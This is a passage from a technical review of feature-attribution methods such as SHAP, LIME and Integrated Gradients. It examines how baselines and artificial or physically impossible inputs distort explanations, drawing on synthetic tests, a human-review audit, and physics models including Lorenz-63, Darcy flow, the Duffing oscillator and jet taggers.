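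Retraining produces a different network from the one that the scores were meant to explain, and the new network can learn to use whatever information remains. An exact constraint makes this worse. On the quarter circle, a model retrained without $x$ can compute it from $y$ and lose no accuracy, and the reverse is also true. Both inputs would therefore appear unimportant in the test, even though removing both would leave nothing to predict from. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) also found that the test's scores have a persistent bias related to how blurry an attribution map is.

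### Tests with a known answer

Most experiments on attribution lack a correct explanation to compare with. Frye and colleagues therefore generated synthetic data for which the correct explanation was known. Each row had 20 features, and in a normal row all 20 were noisy readings of the same hidden value, either 0 or 1. One row in a hundred was an outlier, in which the first five features took the opposite value from the other fifteen. A model trained to detect outliers found every one. A correct explanation of an outlier should give the five highest scores to those first five features.

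In this test, SHAP with the marginal value function got a quarter of the explanations wrong when the noise was smallest and two-thirds when it was largest. The conditional value function was wrong far less often. The marginal method fills in missing features from another row. About half the time, that row has the opposite hidden value from the row being explained, so the method combines zeros and ones in a single input. The model's outputs showed that many of these mixtures looked like outliers, so the method was trying to explain what made a row unusual by comparing it with other unusual rows it had created.

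This is strong evidence that artificial inputs can spoil an explanation even when the model is accurate. The conditional method had an advantage it would rarely have in practice, because the researchers knew the recipe and could use it to calculate the conditional averages. The marginal scores may still describe the program correctly, but someone who asks why a row is an outlier wants to know which features are out of place, and those scores often pointed to the wrong ones.

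Frye and colleagues measured how far a coalition's value is from the model's output for the full input on real data. The table gives the average squared difference for four datasets. The conditional values are estimates from a second network they trained.

| Data | Marginal | Conditional, estimated | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug use, ten yes-or-no answers | 0.0634 | 0.0441 | 1.4 |
| Census income | 0.0344 | 0.0250 | 1.4 |
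| Measurements of abalone, a shellfish | 0.0647 | 0.0200 | 3.2 |
| Handwritten digits | 0.0448 | 0.0121 | 3.7 |

The conditional average minimises this error by definition, so its estimates should have the smaller errors. The error can't reach zero, because part of an input doesn't fully determine the output. For the drug data, the lowest possible error is 0.0436. The ratios are more informative, and are largest for the digits, where neighbouring pixels are correlated, and for the abalone, where seven of the eight features are weights and lengths of the same animal. This suggests that the distortion grows as the features become more closely related, so it could be especially large under exact constraints. However, the four datasets differ in many other ways, so they are only weak evidence of such a trend.

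When Frye and colleagues averaged the marginal scores over the abalone data, one measurement got a large negative value, as if the network would have been more accurate without it. The conditional averages were all positive.

They used the drug data to find out what the conditional scores measure. The data had only ten yes-or-no features, so they could train a separate model on each of the 1,024 feature sets and calculate how much adding each feature improved accuracy on average. These gains matched the conditional scores of a single model trained on all ten features, but not its marginal scores. This supports their argument that the conditional scores of an accurate model reflect how well each feature predicts the outcome.

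Taufiq and colleagues ran a test that favours the marginal value function. They used two features with a correlation of 0.85 and a function that returns the first, and counted how often each method gave the larger score to the second feature, which the function ignores. The marginal value function never did. The conditional one did for more than 30% of 500 points, the density-weighted rule of Yeh and colleagues for about 20%, and ManifoldShap, which keeps only mixed inputs near the data, for 4%.

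They then changed the function so that it also depended on the second feature, but only outside a region that contains 99.9% of the data. The marginal value function now ranked the second feature first for more than half of the points. ManifoldShap did so for about 10%, the fewest of any method. In general, changing a model only where there are no real data can alter its attributions without changing its predictions for real cases.

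The second half of this test is more informative than the first. In the first half, the correct answer is by definition the marginal Shapley value of the function, so no other method could beat the marginal method. In the second half, most of the rankings change even though the function behaves identically on nearly all the data. ManifoldShap's own figure rises from 4% to 10%. If it had run the function only inside the region where nothing changed, its scores would have stayed the same. It probably used some inputs from outside that region, so its protection depends on how accurately the user can estimate where the data lie.

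Neither test involves an exact constraint. In the test by Frye and colleagues, noise spreads the feature values around 0 and 1. In the other, a correlation of 0.85 still allows every combination of two values. The mixtures in both tests are rare or unseen, but possible.

### Eight versions of SHAP in front of reviewers

If the values used to fill in absent features change the scores, they might also change what people do with those scores. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, an audit from April 2026, compared eight versions of Shapley values that differ only in how they fill in absent features. These included zero and mean baselines, the marginal and conditional value functions, and a "joint-marginal" version that draws every absent feature separately, which removes all dependence between them. The audit covered five datasets on health, credit, income and card fraud, with two kinds of model for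 each.

The marginal and joint-marginal versions ranked the features in largely the same order, but the zero baseline's ranking differed from theirs. No version did best on all the usual quality measures. The zero baseline did best when the researchers removed features in order of importance and measured the drop in the model's certainty. A version that fills in values only from cases with a certain range of predictions did best when they added features back, but its scores were the most sensitive to small changes in the input.

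In the human part of the audit, 37 people, including five professional fraud analysts, made 3,735 reviews. In each review, a participant saw a case and the model's risk score, usually with a chart of the four highest-scoring features. The participant then decided whether the case was risky and stated their confidence. Some reviews had no explanation, for comparison.

No version of SHAP reliably made the decisions more accurate, but several made people more confident. Compared with no explanation, the conditional version raised the odds of reporting higher confidence by 58%, and the mean baseline raised them by 49%. The audit describes this as a serious risk of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. A small gain in accuracy remains possible. The joint-marginal version had the highest estimate, with odds of a correct decision 1.19 times those without an explanation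 and an uncertainty range of about 0.8 to 1.7.

Participants' clarity ratings did not depend on whether the inputs behind the scores were realistic. They rated the joint-marginal version clearest, although it is among the most likely to combine values that never occur together. They often found the zero baseline confusing, and its odds of a "clear" rating were 43% below average. The usual quality measures did not predict participants' clarity ratings or confidence either.

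The audit excluded the versions that use a generative model to keep filled-in values realistic, because they were too slow for the intended fraud systems. Its conditional version gave more weight to similar cases, but this can still produce impossible combinations. The participants also judged loans and payments rather than explanations of a physical system, where an expert might recognise an attribution that contradicts a known law.

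## Tests on physical systems whose equations are known

Researchers who know the equations behind their data can compute an explanation from the equations and compare it with the explanation of a trained network. If the two disagree, the network may have learned the equations badly, the baseline may set up a different comparison, or the method may have run the network on inputs that cannot occur. A test is most useful if it can distinguish these causes.

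### Explanations computed from the Lorenz equations

Higgs and colleagues tested seven methods on the Lorenz-63 system, a simplified model of a fluid heated from below. Three numbers describe its state, and they change over time according to

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = 10\,(y-x), \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = x\,(28-z)-y, \qquad \frac{dz}{dt} = xy-\tfrac{8}{3}\,z.$$

A trajectory loops around one wing of the butterfly-shaped attractor for a while and then crosses to the other. Near the crossing, a small change in $x$ or $y$ can change which wing it loops around next.

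The researchers trained a network with three hidden layers on about 128,000 states from one long trajectory to predict the state 0.25 time units ahead. On states from the end of that trajectory, the network had an R² of 0.9999, where 1 means no error.

To get an explanation that doesn't involve the network, they calculated how a small change in the starting state grows. If $\delta$ is the change, the equations imply

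$$\frac{d\delta}{dt} = \begin{pmatrix} -10 & 10 & 0 \\ 28-z & -1 & -x \\ y & x & -\tfrac{8}{3} \end{pmatrix}\delta.$$

Solving this along the trajectory for 0.25 time units gives nine slopes $J_{ji}$, each the change in forecast variable $j$ per unit change in starting variable $i$. Weather forecasters call this the tangent-linear model and use it to study how errors in the starting state affect a forecast. Higgs and colleagues obtained three physical references by putting the slopes into the formulas of existing explanation methods. In the table, $s$ is the starting state and $b$ the average state.

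| Physical reference | Formula | Methods it matches |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | $J_{ji}(s)$ | Slope of the network's output |
| State-weighted | $s_i\,J_{ji}(s)$ | Input times slope; layer-wise relevance propagation |
| Path-integrated | $(s_i-b_i)\int_0^1 J_{ji}\bigl(b+\alpha(s-b)\bigr)\,d\alpha$ | Integrated Gradients; exact Shapley values |

Layer-wise relevance propagation passes the prediction back through the network and divides it among the inputs of each layer. The study included three versions of this method, but neither LIME nor ablation.

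The path-integrated reference uses the Integrated Gradients formula, and none of the references uses the Shapley formula. The two formulas can give different scores for the same function. For $f = xy^2$ at (1, 1) with a baseline of (0, 0), Integrated Gradients gives ⅓ for $x$ and ⅔ for $y$, while the Shapley values are ½ each. SHAP may therefore differ from its reference even if the network has learned the equations perfectly.

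### Where the altered states lie

The state-weighted formula implicitly compares each state with the all-zero state, an unstable resting point that lies off the attractor. A small displacement from that point along its most unstable direction grows about 19-fold within the forecast time.

This makes zero a poor reference for raw coordinates. On the attractor, $z$ averages about 23.5, so a state with an average $z$ gets a score of about 23.5 times the slope. In the maps of input times slope, $z$ had large scores near the top of the attractor, where it is furthest from zero. The comparison is also sensitive to the exact reference, because moving the reference by 0.1 in the unstable direction changes the forecast made from it by about 1.9.

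The researchers used the mean state as the baseline for SHAP and Integrated Gradients. The Lorenz equations stay the same if $x$ and $y$ both change sign, so both average zero over a long trajectory, and the mean state is about (0, 0, 23.5). If $x$ and $y$ are zero, they stay zero while $z$ shrinks, so a system started at the mean state would move towards the resting point and never loop around either wing. A trajectory that keeps looping therefore never passes through the mean state.

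With three inputs, six of the eight coalitions mix the real state with the mean state. The attractor consists of very thin sheets, so the mixed states generally miss it. For example, keeping only $x$ gives points $(x, 0, 23.5)$ on a straight line, which crosses a thin sheet only at isolated points. Keeping only $z$ gives $(0, 0, z)$, from which the system again decays towards rest.

Each of these mixtures is still strictly possible, because the Lorenz equations accept any three numbers as a starting state and give exactly one forecast for each. From the mean state, for example, the forecast is about (0, 0, 12.1). The network's output for a mixed state can therefore be checked against the correct forecast, whereas a point off the quarter circle has no correct output.

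### Three groups of methods

Higgs and colleagues compared all the methods at 500 states, with nine scores for each state. The methods fell into three groups, matching the three rows of the table. Scores in the first group had almost no correlation with those in the second (−0.08 to 0.02). Ignoring the signs of the scores increased the correlation to as much as 0.35, so much of the disagreement was about whether an input raises or lowers the forecast.

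The groups measure different things, which is clearest at the crossing between the wings. The slopes are largest there, because a small change can send the system to the other wing. Yet input times slope gives $x$ and $y$ low scores because both are close to zero, and Integrated Gradients gives all three inputs low scores. The results are consistent, since the forecast at the crossing is very sensitive to $x$ and $y$ but their values hardly differ from the baseline. A scientist who called both kinds of score "importance" would reach opposite conclusions about the same place.

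The researchers measured agreement with physics by checking whether a method's scores had the right sign, identified the most influential input, ranked the inputs correctly, and were large where the reference was large. The signs agreed with the matched reference in 90–100% of cases, but they also agreed with a mismatched reference in 65–76%. The sizes of the scores distinguished matched from mismatched references more clearly. Their correlation with the matched reference was 0.86–0.99, except for one version of relevance propagation that passes back only positive contributions. Their correlation with a mismatched reference was 0.19–0.33.

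SHAP grouped with its matched physical reference. The researchers computed that reference by solving the equations at states between the mean and the real state, most of which also lie off the attractor. The agreement suggests that the network behaved reasonably at many states it had never seen. The study clearly shows that SHAP runs the network on off-attractor states, but it gives little evidence that this damaged the scores.

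Higgs and colleagues say that nobody has yet quantified the damage in realistic models of the Earth system, and they call Lorenz-63 a best case. The network had only three inputs and many training states, and the equations are smooth, so it probably didn't need to extrapolate far. A weather model has far more inputs and many more ways to combine them wrongly.

### Good forecasts and poor agreement with physics

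The researchers also measured each method's accuracy at each state, defining error as one minus the cosine of the angle between the method's list of nine scores and the reference list. They compared this error with how unevenly the equations stretch small changes at that state, measured as the ratio of the largest stretching factor to the smallest.

For six of the seven methods, the error fell as the ratio rose, with correlations between −0.46 and −0.80. The network's forecast error instead rose with the ratio (correlation 0.23). The explanations therefore tended to agree better with physics in the unstable crossing, where the forecasts were worse, than on the stable wings.

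Higgs and colleagues attribute this to how errors grow. On the wings, small changes in the starting state have little time to grow, so a network can have the wrong slopes and still forecast well. In the crossing, the network's slopes followed the main direction of growth, which suggests that it had learned the real dynamics there. Its forecast errors were larger in the crossing, as one would expect of any model of a chaotic system.

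Part of the trend may come from the measure itself, because the cosine depends on how large an error is relative to the slopes. If the true slopes are (10, 1) and a method gives (10, 1.5), the measure is 0.0012. If the true slopes are (1, 1) and the method gives (1, 1.5), the same absolute error produces a measure of 0.019, about 16 times higher. In the Lorenz system, the product of the three stretching factors is the same at every state, about 0.033 over the forecast time. When the ratio is high, the largest factor is therefore usually large too, and so are the slopes. The explanations may have had similar absolute errors everywhere and only looked better where the slopes were large.

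The correlation of 0.23 between forecast error and the ratio is also weak, so "least reliable where the AI forecasts best" describes a tendency, and only for this system. It is much safer to conclude that a network can forecast with an R² of 0.9999 without having learned the right slopes, so accurate forecasts don't guarantee a correct explanation.

### Zero heat and zero permeability

Stiller and colleagues varied the baseline while keeping the network fixed. A zero baseline worked well for some equations and badly for others, for reasons that follow from the equations.

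Heat spreading along a rod follows

$$\frac{\partial u}{\partial t} = 0.01\,\frac{\partial^2 u}{\partial x^2},$$

where $u$ is the temperature. The equation is linear, so the later temperature at any point is a sum of separate contributions from all parts of the starting profile. Setting one part to zero removes exactly its own contribution and leaves the others unchanged. A rod with a patch at zero degrees is also a possible rod, so the baseline causes no physical contradiction.

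Fluid seeping through rock behaves differently. In the Darcy flow test, the network receives a map of the permeability $a$ and predicts the pressure $u$, which satisfies

$$-\nabla\cdot(a\,\nabla u) = 1.$$

The 1 on the right means that fluid enters at the same rate everywhere, and the left side is the rate at which it flows away. Fluid keeps entering a cell with zero permeability but cannot leave, so the left side is 0 and the right side is 1. No steady pressure solves the equation, but the network still returns a number. The zero baseline, a map with no permeability anywhere, has this problem in every cell.

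A simpler case shows what a zero baseline does to the scores even if a solution exists. Suppose that a fixed pressure difference drives water through three equally thick layers, one after another, with permeabilities of 1, 2 and 4. In suitable units, the flow is

$$\frac{1}{\tfrac{1}{1}+\tfrac{1}{2}+\tfrac{1}{4}} \approx 0.571.$$

With a zero baseline, the flow is zero unless all three layers have their true values, so each layer gets a third of 0.571, or 0.19. The least permeable layer gets the same score as the most permeable. If the baseline is instead the mean permeability of 2.33, the Shapley values are about −0.26, −0.03 and 0.09, showing that the first layer reduces the flow relative to that baseline and the third increases it. In two dimensions, water can flow around a blocked cell, so the zero-baseline scores need not be equal, but they still measure the effect of blocking cells.

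Stiller and colleagues compared the two baselines on the two-dimensional Darcy flow network, filling absent cells with either zero or the average permeability of the map being explained. In their example, the zero baseline gave most of the credit to the few cells around the explained point that controlled the flow into it, while the mean baseline spread credit across the whole map.

The second test case was diffusion–sorption, in which a dissolved substance spreads through a porous material and partly sticks to it. The equation divides the speed of spreading by

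$$R(u) = 1 + 4.83\,u^{-0.6},$$

where $u$ is the concentration and the numbers come from the study's settings. At a concentration of 1, $R$ is 5.8, and at 0.01 it is about 77. As the concentration approaches zero, $R$ grows without limit. A clean patch is possible, unlike a cell that takes in fluid and never releases it, but it strongly slows the substance down. Setting a patch to zero therefore changes both how much substance there is and how easily the rest can spread.

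The table gives medians over 30 test inputs with three explained points each. The fit measures how well the sum of the scores predicts the network's output for 10,000 random coalitions, where 1 is perfect.

| Equation and baseline | Fit, 64 cells | Fit, 1,024 cells | Correlation between the two baselines' maps, 1,024 cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darcy flow, zero | 0.904 | 0.950 | −0.24 |
| Darcy flow, mean | 0.963 | 0.985 | −0.24 |
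| Diffusion–sorption, zero | 0.947 | 0.994 | −0.02 |
| Diffusion–sorption, mean | 0.996 | 0.915 | −0.02 |

The fit was high for both baselines, although their maps had nothing in common. A user who relied on the fit would have accepted both maps and could not have known which described a blockage. The measure uses the same baseline as the scores, so it only tests whether the scores summarise the network's response to that baseline. It can't detect that the altered inputs are physically absurd.

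The fits are for OperatorSHAP, a second network that Stiller and colleagues trained to estimate Shapley values in a single step. Kernel SHAP has a further source of error, which is sampling noise. On the Darcy data with a zero baseline, its scores for 64 cells had a correlation of 0.999 with an estimate that used much more computation. For 1,024 cells and about 2,000 runs of the network, the correlation fell to 0.08. The map at that resolution was mostly sampling noise, regardless of the baseline or the network.

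Stiller and colleagues advise using a mean where zero is not allowed, but this works only with a suitable mean. In the diffusion–sorption test, the concentration at the inflow end is always 1. The average over one profile is lower, so filling the inflow end with it violates the boundary condition, just as zero does. Averaging each point separately over the training set avoids this, because every profile in the set has the value 1 at the inflow end.

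### When the network copies its input

For a few linear equations, Stiller and colleagues could also calculate the correct explanation exactly. For the heat equation, it is a smooth bump around the explained point, multiplied by the starting temperatures. The heat network's explanation matched this closely.

The other equation was advection, in which a profile moves sideways without changing shape. After 0.3 time units at a speed of 1, the value at a point is the starting value 0.3 units upstream, so all the credit belongs to that upstream location. The explanation assigned some credit there, but its highest peak was at the explained point, where the starting value has no influence on the true solution there. The researchers traced this peak to connections inside the network that pass each input value directly to the output at the same point. The explanation for a network of a different design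 also assigned credit to the upstream location.

Here the peak is an error of the surrogate, not of the baseline, because zero is a possible value, any starting profile can move sideways, and the correct answer is known for all of them. But the error may do little harm in ordinary forecasts. The training profiles are mostly smooth, so neighbouring points have similar values, which other parts of the network could use to cancel the copied value. This cancellation may fail if SHAP changes the value at one point alone. The scores would then reflect an error that matters for jagged profiles but hardly affects smooth ones.

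GraphCast, an AI weather model, showed a similar fault. In work reviewed by Higgs and colleagues, Tian and colleagues (2026) compared its slopes with those of a conventional weather model. GraphCast had a false sensitivity at the point where they changed the input, and it overestimated the effect of moisture by a factor of ten. In contrast, Baño-Medina and colleagues (2025) found that another AI model closely matched a physical model for the storm Xynthia. In both models, the same narrow band of moist air was the main cause of the storm's intensification. Because these studies compared slopes, they test what the networks learned but not how SHAP or LIME behaves.

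### An arc furnace and a score that favours slopes

SHAP and LIME did badly in an earlier test on steelmaking. Kantz, Staudinger and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Industrial Process Modelling*, used a chemical simulation of an electric arc furnace. They simulated about 10,000 batches of steel, varying the oxygen supply, arc power and amounts of carbon and other materials. Their models predicted the steel's carbon content. Automatic differentiation gave the true slope of the simulated carbon content with respect to each varied input.

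For each batch, they multiplied every explanation score by the value of its feature and then rescaled the results to run from 0 to 1. They did the same with the true slopes. The final score was

$$1 - \text{average squared difference between the two sets of numbers},$$

so a perfect match gives 1. Explanations of models fed with random inputs scored about 0.5 to 0.6.

Methods that average the model's slopes over similar cases did well, especially on a model built from decision trees. SHAP and LIME did not recover the true slopes. They also failed on a much simpler function with two inputs, even without noise.

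That simpler test rules out impossible inputs as the main cause, because its two inputs varied independently between −5 and 5, so any combination was possible. Kantz and colleagues acknowledge that their score favours methods that estimate slopes. SHAP and LIME probably failed for this reason, since SHAP does not measure slopes.

The scoring formula can give a correct SHAP explanation the worst possible score. Consider the function $x_1 + x_2$ at (−3, 2), with both inputs averaging zero. Both slopes are 1, so multiplying them by the features gives −3 and 2, which rescale to 0 and 1. The correct SHAP scores are already −3 and 2, but the formula multiplies them by the features again. This gives 9 and 4, which rescale to 1 and 0, the reverse of the values from the slopes, so the explanation scores 0.

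The furnace data contain dependent inputs. Besides the controls, the researchers recorded the metal's temperature and the composition of the slag, the layer of molten waste on top. Both depend on how the furnace was run, so a method that changes the arc's power but not the temperature may create inputs for a batch that the furnace could not produce. The published comparison doesn't separate the effect of such batches from the mismatch between SHAP scores and slopes, so it provides little evidence about how harmful these batches are.

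### Running SHAP on the simulation itself

A different design removes the network altogether. Grosche (2021), in *Model-Agnostic Machine Learning Explainability for Regression Tasks in Physical Systems*, applied SHAP and LIME to the Duffing oscillator, which follows

$$\frac{d^2x}{dt^2} + \delta\,\frac{dx}{dt} - x + x^3 = 0.37\cos(1.2\,t).$$

The equation describes an object in a landscape with two valleys, at $x = -1$ and $x = 1$. A periodic force pushes the object back and forth, and friction of strength $\delta$ slows it down. The inputs are the starting position, the starting velocity and the time, and the outputs are the position and velocity at that time. Grosche ran both methods first on the numerical simulation and then on two networks trained to imitate it. Explanations of the simulation cannot contain a surrogate's errors, so a difference between them and a network's explanations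 points to what the network learned.

With strong friction ($\delta = 1$), most objects end up in one valley and stay there. SHAP attributed the final position mostly to the starting position and velocity, as Grosche expected, and the final velocity mostly to time. It also showed the periodicity of the driving force once the simulation used short enough time steps. For the smaller of the two networks, which had failed to learn the oscillation, SHAP attributed very little to time.

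LIME also identified the starting position and velocity as important for the final position, but it missed the role of time. Grosche attributes this to LIME's neighbourhood, which covered several oscillations, so a straight-line fit averaged them out. With the settings used, a perturbed copy at a distance of 1 still had about half its full weight, although each input only ranged from 0 to 1. Grosche tried other neighbourhood widths, but LIME still missed the role of time. LIME's explanations also looked the same for the good network and the poor one.

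Grosche judged most of these results against a physicist's understanding of the system rather than a calculated reference, so "SHAP succeeded" means that its scores agreed with that understanding. Grosche also compared SHAP's scores with the slopes of the simulation and concluded that the slopes had failed, whereas Kantz and colleagues had treated the slopes as the truth and faulted SHAP.

The two valleys explain why slopes and SHAP scores differ. An object starting at rest at $x = 1$ stays in the right-hand valley, and so does one starting at 1.01, so the slope with respect to the starting position is close to zero once the object has settled. SHAP compares this start with many others, some of which end in the left-hand valley, so it assigns the starting position a large score. Both results are correct, and neither is a suitable standard for judging the other.

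### An energy that does not fit the motion

The Duffing study also contains a test with an exact constraint. Grosche added the starting energy as a fourth input, although the starting position $x_0$ and velocity $v_0$ already determine it:

$$E = \tfrac{1}{2}v_0^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}x_0^2 + \tfrac{1}{4}x_0^4.$$

An object at rest at $x_0 = 1$ has an energy of −0.25, and one at rest at $x_0 = 2$ has an energy of 2. If SHAP keeps the position and velocity of the first object and takes the energy from the second, the resulting input is physically impossible, because an object at $x_0 = 1$ with an energy of 2 would have a speed of about 2.1 rather than being at rest.

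The simulation returns the same motion whatever energy it receives, and SHAP correctly gave the energy column a score of zero. Impossible inputs did no harm here, because the simulation's response to them was known and simple. LIME gave the energy about as much credit as the time. A likely cause is chance patterns among LIME's 500 perturbed copies, since LIME also gave some credit to a column of random numbers. Grosche's explanation, that different energies correspond to different starting conditions, is less likely because LIME draws the perturbed values of each feature separately, so a changed energy in its copies carries no information about the position.

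The deeper network learned from data that included the energy. SHAP gave the energy little credit in most cases but much more when the energy was about 2 or higher. Grosche suspects that the network used high energies to predict that an object would cross into the other valley. This is plausible, but the scores can't confirm it. The data contained very few such cases and no examples of what to predict when the energy contradicts the motion. The high scores could come from a useful rule for real cases or from an arbitrary response to impossible ones.

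### Telling the three errors apart

Comparing explanation methods does not show which error is present. Alishiri and Arzani (2026), in *Self-explainable Operator Learning for Discovering Spatial Patterns in Functional Data*, studied blood flow and unsteady air flow with a model that adds up contributions from different regions. They report that these contributions agree overall with Kernel SHAP, with a masking method similar to ablation, and with a method based on the network's internal activity. This agreement is reassuring, but Kernel SHAP and the masking method alter the inputs in similar ways and could share the same faults.

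When a system's equations are known, running one method on both the network and the equations, with the same baseline and the same altered inputs, isolates the network's error. Running it on the equations with two different possible baselines isolates the effect of the baseline. The table shows how close each experiment comes to these comparisons.

| Experiment | Error of the network | Effect of the baseline | Effect of impossible inputs |
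|---|---|---|---|
| Lorenz-63 | Isolated for slopes and Integrated Gradients; for SHAP, mixed with a difference in formulas | Mixed with a difference in formulas | Not tested, since the equations accept every mixture |
| Advection | Isolated | Not tested | Not tested, since any profile can move |
| Darcy flow | Not separated | Large, but mixed with the impossible zero | Mixed with the effect of the baseline |
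| Diffusion–sorption | Not separated | Large | Possible only at the inflow end |
| Arc furnace | Visible for methods that measure slopes | Not tested | Not separated |
| Duffing oscillator with energy | Visible by comparing the simulation with the networks | Not tested | Harmless in the simulation; unclear in the network |

Impossible inputs are the hardest to isolate because the equations often define no correct output for them, and without one, there is no way to measure the network's error. The Lorenz equations define a correct forecast for every state, however unusual. But the Darcy equation has no solution for a blocked cell that keeps receiving fluid, and the Duffing equation does not determine how an object moves if its energy contradicts its speed.

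The Duffing system would still allow a direct test of how energies that contradict the motion affect the scores. A researcher could take the network trained with the energy column and explain its predictions twice, using real cases as the background and treating only position, velocity and time as features. In the first run, the energy in each altered input would come from the background case. In the second, the researcher would recalculate it from the altered input's position and velocity. The network, background cases and scoring formula would stay the same, so any difference in the scores would come from the contradictory energies.

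## What published scientific studies do and what they can show

Most scientists who use SHAP or ablation have no correct explanation to compare the scores with. They can still check which inputs went into the model and whether those inputs could exist.

### Setting a dependent feature to zero

A jet is a spray of particles that flies out of a high-energy collision. Rai and Ganguly (2026), in *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, examined a network that separates the jets of top quarks from ordinary jets. It gives a top jet a higher score than an ordinary one about 98% of the time. For each pair of particles, the network receives the logarithms of four quantities. If $a$ is the smaller of the two particles' momenta across the beam, $b$ the larger and $\Delta$ the distance between their directions, the first three are

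$$k_T = a\,\Delta, \qquad z = \frac{a}{a+b}, \qquad \Delta.$$

The fourth is $m^2$, the squared mass of the pair taken as one object.

Rai and Ganguly set one of these logarithms at a time to zero, ran the network again, and recorded the change in the logit difference, which is the logarithm of the odds that a jet came from a top quark. Zeroing $\ln k_T$ changed the average logit difference by 4.44, and zeroing $\ln z$ changed it by 2.69. A change of 4.44 multiplies or divides the odds by about 85. They conclude that $\ln k_T$ is the most causally important of the pair features.

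Setting a logarithm to zero sets the quantity itself to one. The table shows this for two particles with momenta of 20 and 80 GeV, separated by a distance of 0.2.

| Feature | True value | Value if the logarithm is zero | Possible alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $k_T$ | 4 GeV | 1 GeV | Yes |
| $z$ | 0.2 | 1 | No |
| $\Delta$ | 0.2 | 1 | Yes for one pair, but not for every pair in a jet |
| $m^2$ | 64 GeV² | 1 GeV² | Yes |

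The smaller of two momenta is at most half of their sum, so $z$ cannot exceed 0.5 and $\ln z$ cannot exceed −0.69. No pair of particles can therefore have $\ln z = 0$. Setting $\ln\Delta$ to zero for the whole jet puts every particle at a distance of 1 from every other. This is geometrically impossible for most jets, which contain up to 200 particles, because at most three points on a plane can all be equally far apart.

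The features also determine one another. For light particles that fly close together, $m^2 \approx ab\,\Delta^2$, and substituting the definitions gives

$$m^2 \approx k_T^2\,\frac{1-z}{z}.$$

In the example, $m^2 = 16 \times 0.8/0.2 = 64$. Changing $k_T$ to 1 while keeping $z$ at 0.2 should reduce $m^2$ to 4, but the network still receives 64. The network also receives each particle's momentum, energy and direction, which determine all four pair features exactly. The test leaves the particle inputs unchanged, so zeroing any pair feature gives the network two contradictory descriptions of the same jet.

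The paper does not describe shifting or rescaling the logarithms. If the code did standardise them first, zero would stand for the average and $\ln z$ would have a possible value, but that value would still be inconsistent with the other inputs.

The signs of the two results are also hard to reconcile. Rai and Ganguly report +4.44 for $\ln k_T$ and state that a positive change is a degradation, but they then report +2.69 for $\ln z$ and conclude that the network performs slightly better without it. No single convention gives both readings. If a positive change means worse performance, removing $\ln z$ made the network perform worse. If it means that the network's output moved toward the top-jet label, both changes improve performance on top jets and worsen it on ordinary ones.

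An average logit difference is a poor measure of performance, because adding the same number to every jet's output changes the average but not the ranking of the jets. The paper suggests that $\ln z$ may make the network rely more on soft fragments, so that removing it suppresses a confounding signal. But the number this explains has an unclear sign and was computed from an input that cannot exist.

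Another test in the same paper shows how strongly this network reacts to unfamiliar jets. Rai and Ganguly added random noise to the particles, and at every noise level they tried, the network classified the jets as ordinary with high confidence. This happened even when they rebuilt physically valid particles from the noisy values. They recommend altering inputs only in ways that keep them close to the data, which zeroing a pair feature doesn't do. Some of the 4.44 may therefore come from the input being unfamiliar rather than from the loss of $k_T$. The paper's main finding, that six of the network's sixteen attention heads do most of the classifying, rests on other tests.

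### Who is to blame for a surprising score

Vent, Winterhalder and Plehn (2026), in *The Physics Behind ML-based Quark-Gluon Taggers*, noticed a form of the problem in their own work. Gluons radiate more than quarks, so their jets tend to be wider and contain more particles. The researchers trained a small network to distinguish quark jets from gluon jets using four numbers: the count of particles, the girth (the average distance from the jet's axis, weighted by momentum), a measure of how unevenly the particles share the momentum, and a measure of how widely the momentum is spread.

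SHAP gave low girth a negative score, which counts towards "gluon", although narrow jets are typical of quarks. Vent and colleagues attribute this to a limitation of SHAP, not a failure of the classifier. They argue that Kernel SHAP misses how particle count and girth are related because it fills in the count without regard to the girth.

Some of the resulting inputs are certainly impossible. The measure of uneven sharing is

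$$p_TD = \frac{\sqrt{\sum_i p_i^2}}{\sum_i p_i},$$

where $p_i$ is the momentum of particle $i$. It is smallest when all $n$ particles carry the same momentum, and it then equals $1/\sqrt{n}$. A jet of ten particles can't have a value below 0.32. If SHAP keeps a count of ten and takes a value of 0.2 from a larger jet, it describes a jet that arithmetic forbids.

The surprising score can still be correct. Suppose a classifier's score for "quark" is $-2n + w$, where $n$ and $w$ are the standardised particle count and girth, which have a correlation of 0.8. For a narrow jet with $w = -1$, the marginal Shapley value of girth is −1, towards "gluon". But narrow jets usually have few particles, with an average $n$ of −0.8, so their average score is $1.6 - 1 = 0.6$, towards "quark". Both numbers are correct. Narrow jets are more often quark jets, but for a given number of particles, a narrower jet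 gets a lower "quark" score from this classifier.

SHAP may therefore have described the network correctly. Vent and colleagues say that low girth should favour "quark" when the number of particles is fixed. They could test this by comparing real narrow and wide jets that have the same number of particles.

The researchers instead replaced girth with a ratio of two other width measures that is less correlated with the particle count. This made the scores easier to interpret, but it required training a new network. The AUC, the chance that a quark jet scores higher than a gluon jet, rose from 0.863 to 0.872. Because the two sets of scores explain different networks, the improvement can't show that SHAP was wrong about the first one. The same problem affects their observation that the measure of momentum spread reversed its apparent effect when they used a different set of correlated inputs.

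They recommend three nearly uncorrelated inputs, for which SHAP ranks the particle count first, as physicists expect. The model performs somewhat worse with these inputs, with an AUC of 0.865 compared with 0.884 for a set of seven. Low correlation is also a weaker safeguard than it seems, because uncorrelated inputs can still depend on each other. The sine and cosine of angles spread evenly around a full circle have zero correlation, yet each almost determines the other. Agreement with expectations is reassuring, but it can't be the only test, because researchers who blame the method whenever a score surprises them and trust it otherwise can't learn anything new from the scores.

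### An error that falls as more input disappears

*Assessment of non-intrusive sensing in wall-bounded turbulence through explainable deep learning* (Cremades, Freibergs and colleagues, 2025) contains more direct evidence that altered inputs disturb a scientific model. The researchers simulated water-like flow over a flat wall. Their network takes maps of the pressure on the wall, the friction along the flow and the friction across it, and predicts the velocity a short distance above the wall. Each map has 192 × 192 points. They used Deep SHAP to score every point of every map by its effect on the network's error.

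The paper states that the method assumes independent features. Its baseline, which the paper calls "non-informative", is the average pressure and friction. But uniform pressure and friction across the wall are informative to a physicist, because smooth flow without turbulence would produce them. Such a flow satisfies the equations but never occurs in the turbulent channel. Mixtures of the average with a turbulent map are even stranger, though it is hard to say whether they are strictly impossible, because the pressure at the wall depends on the whole flow above it.

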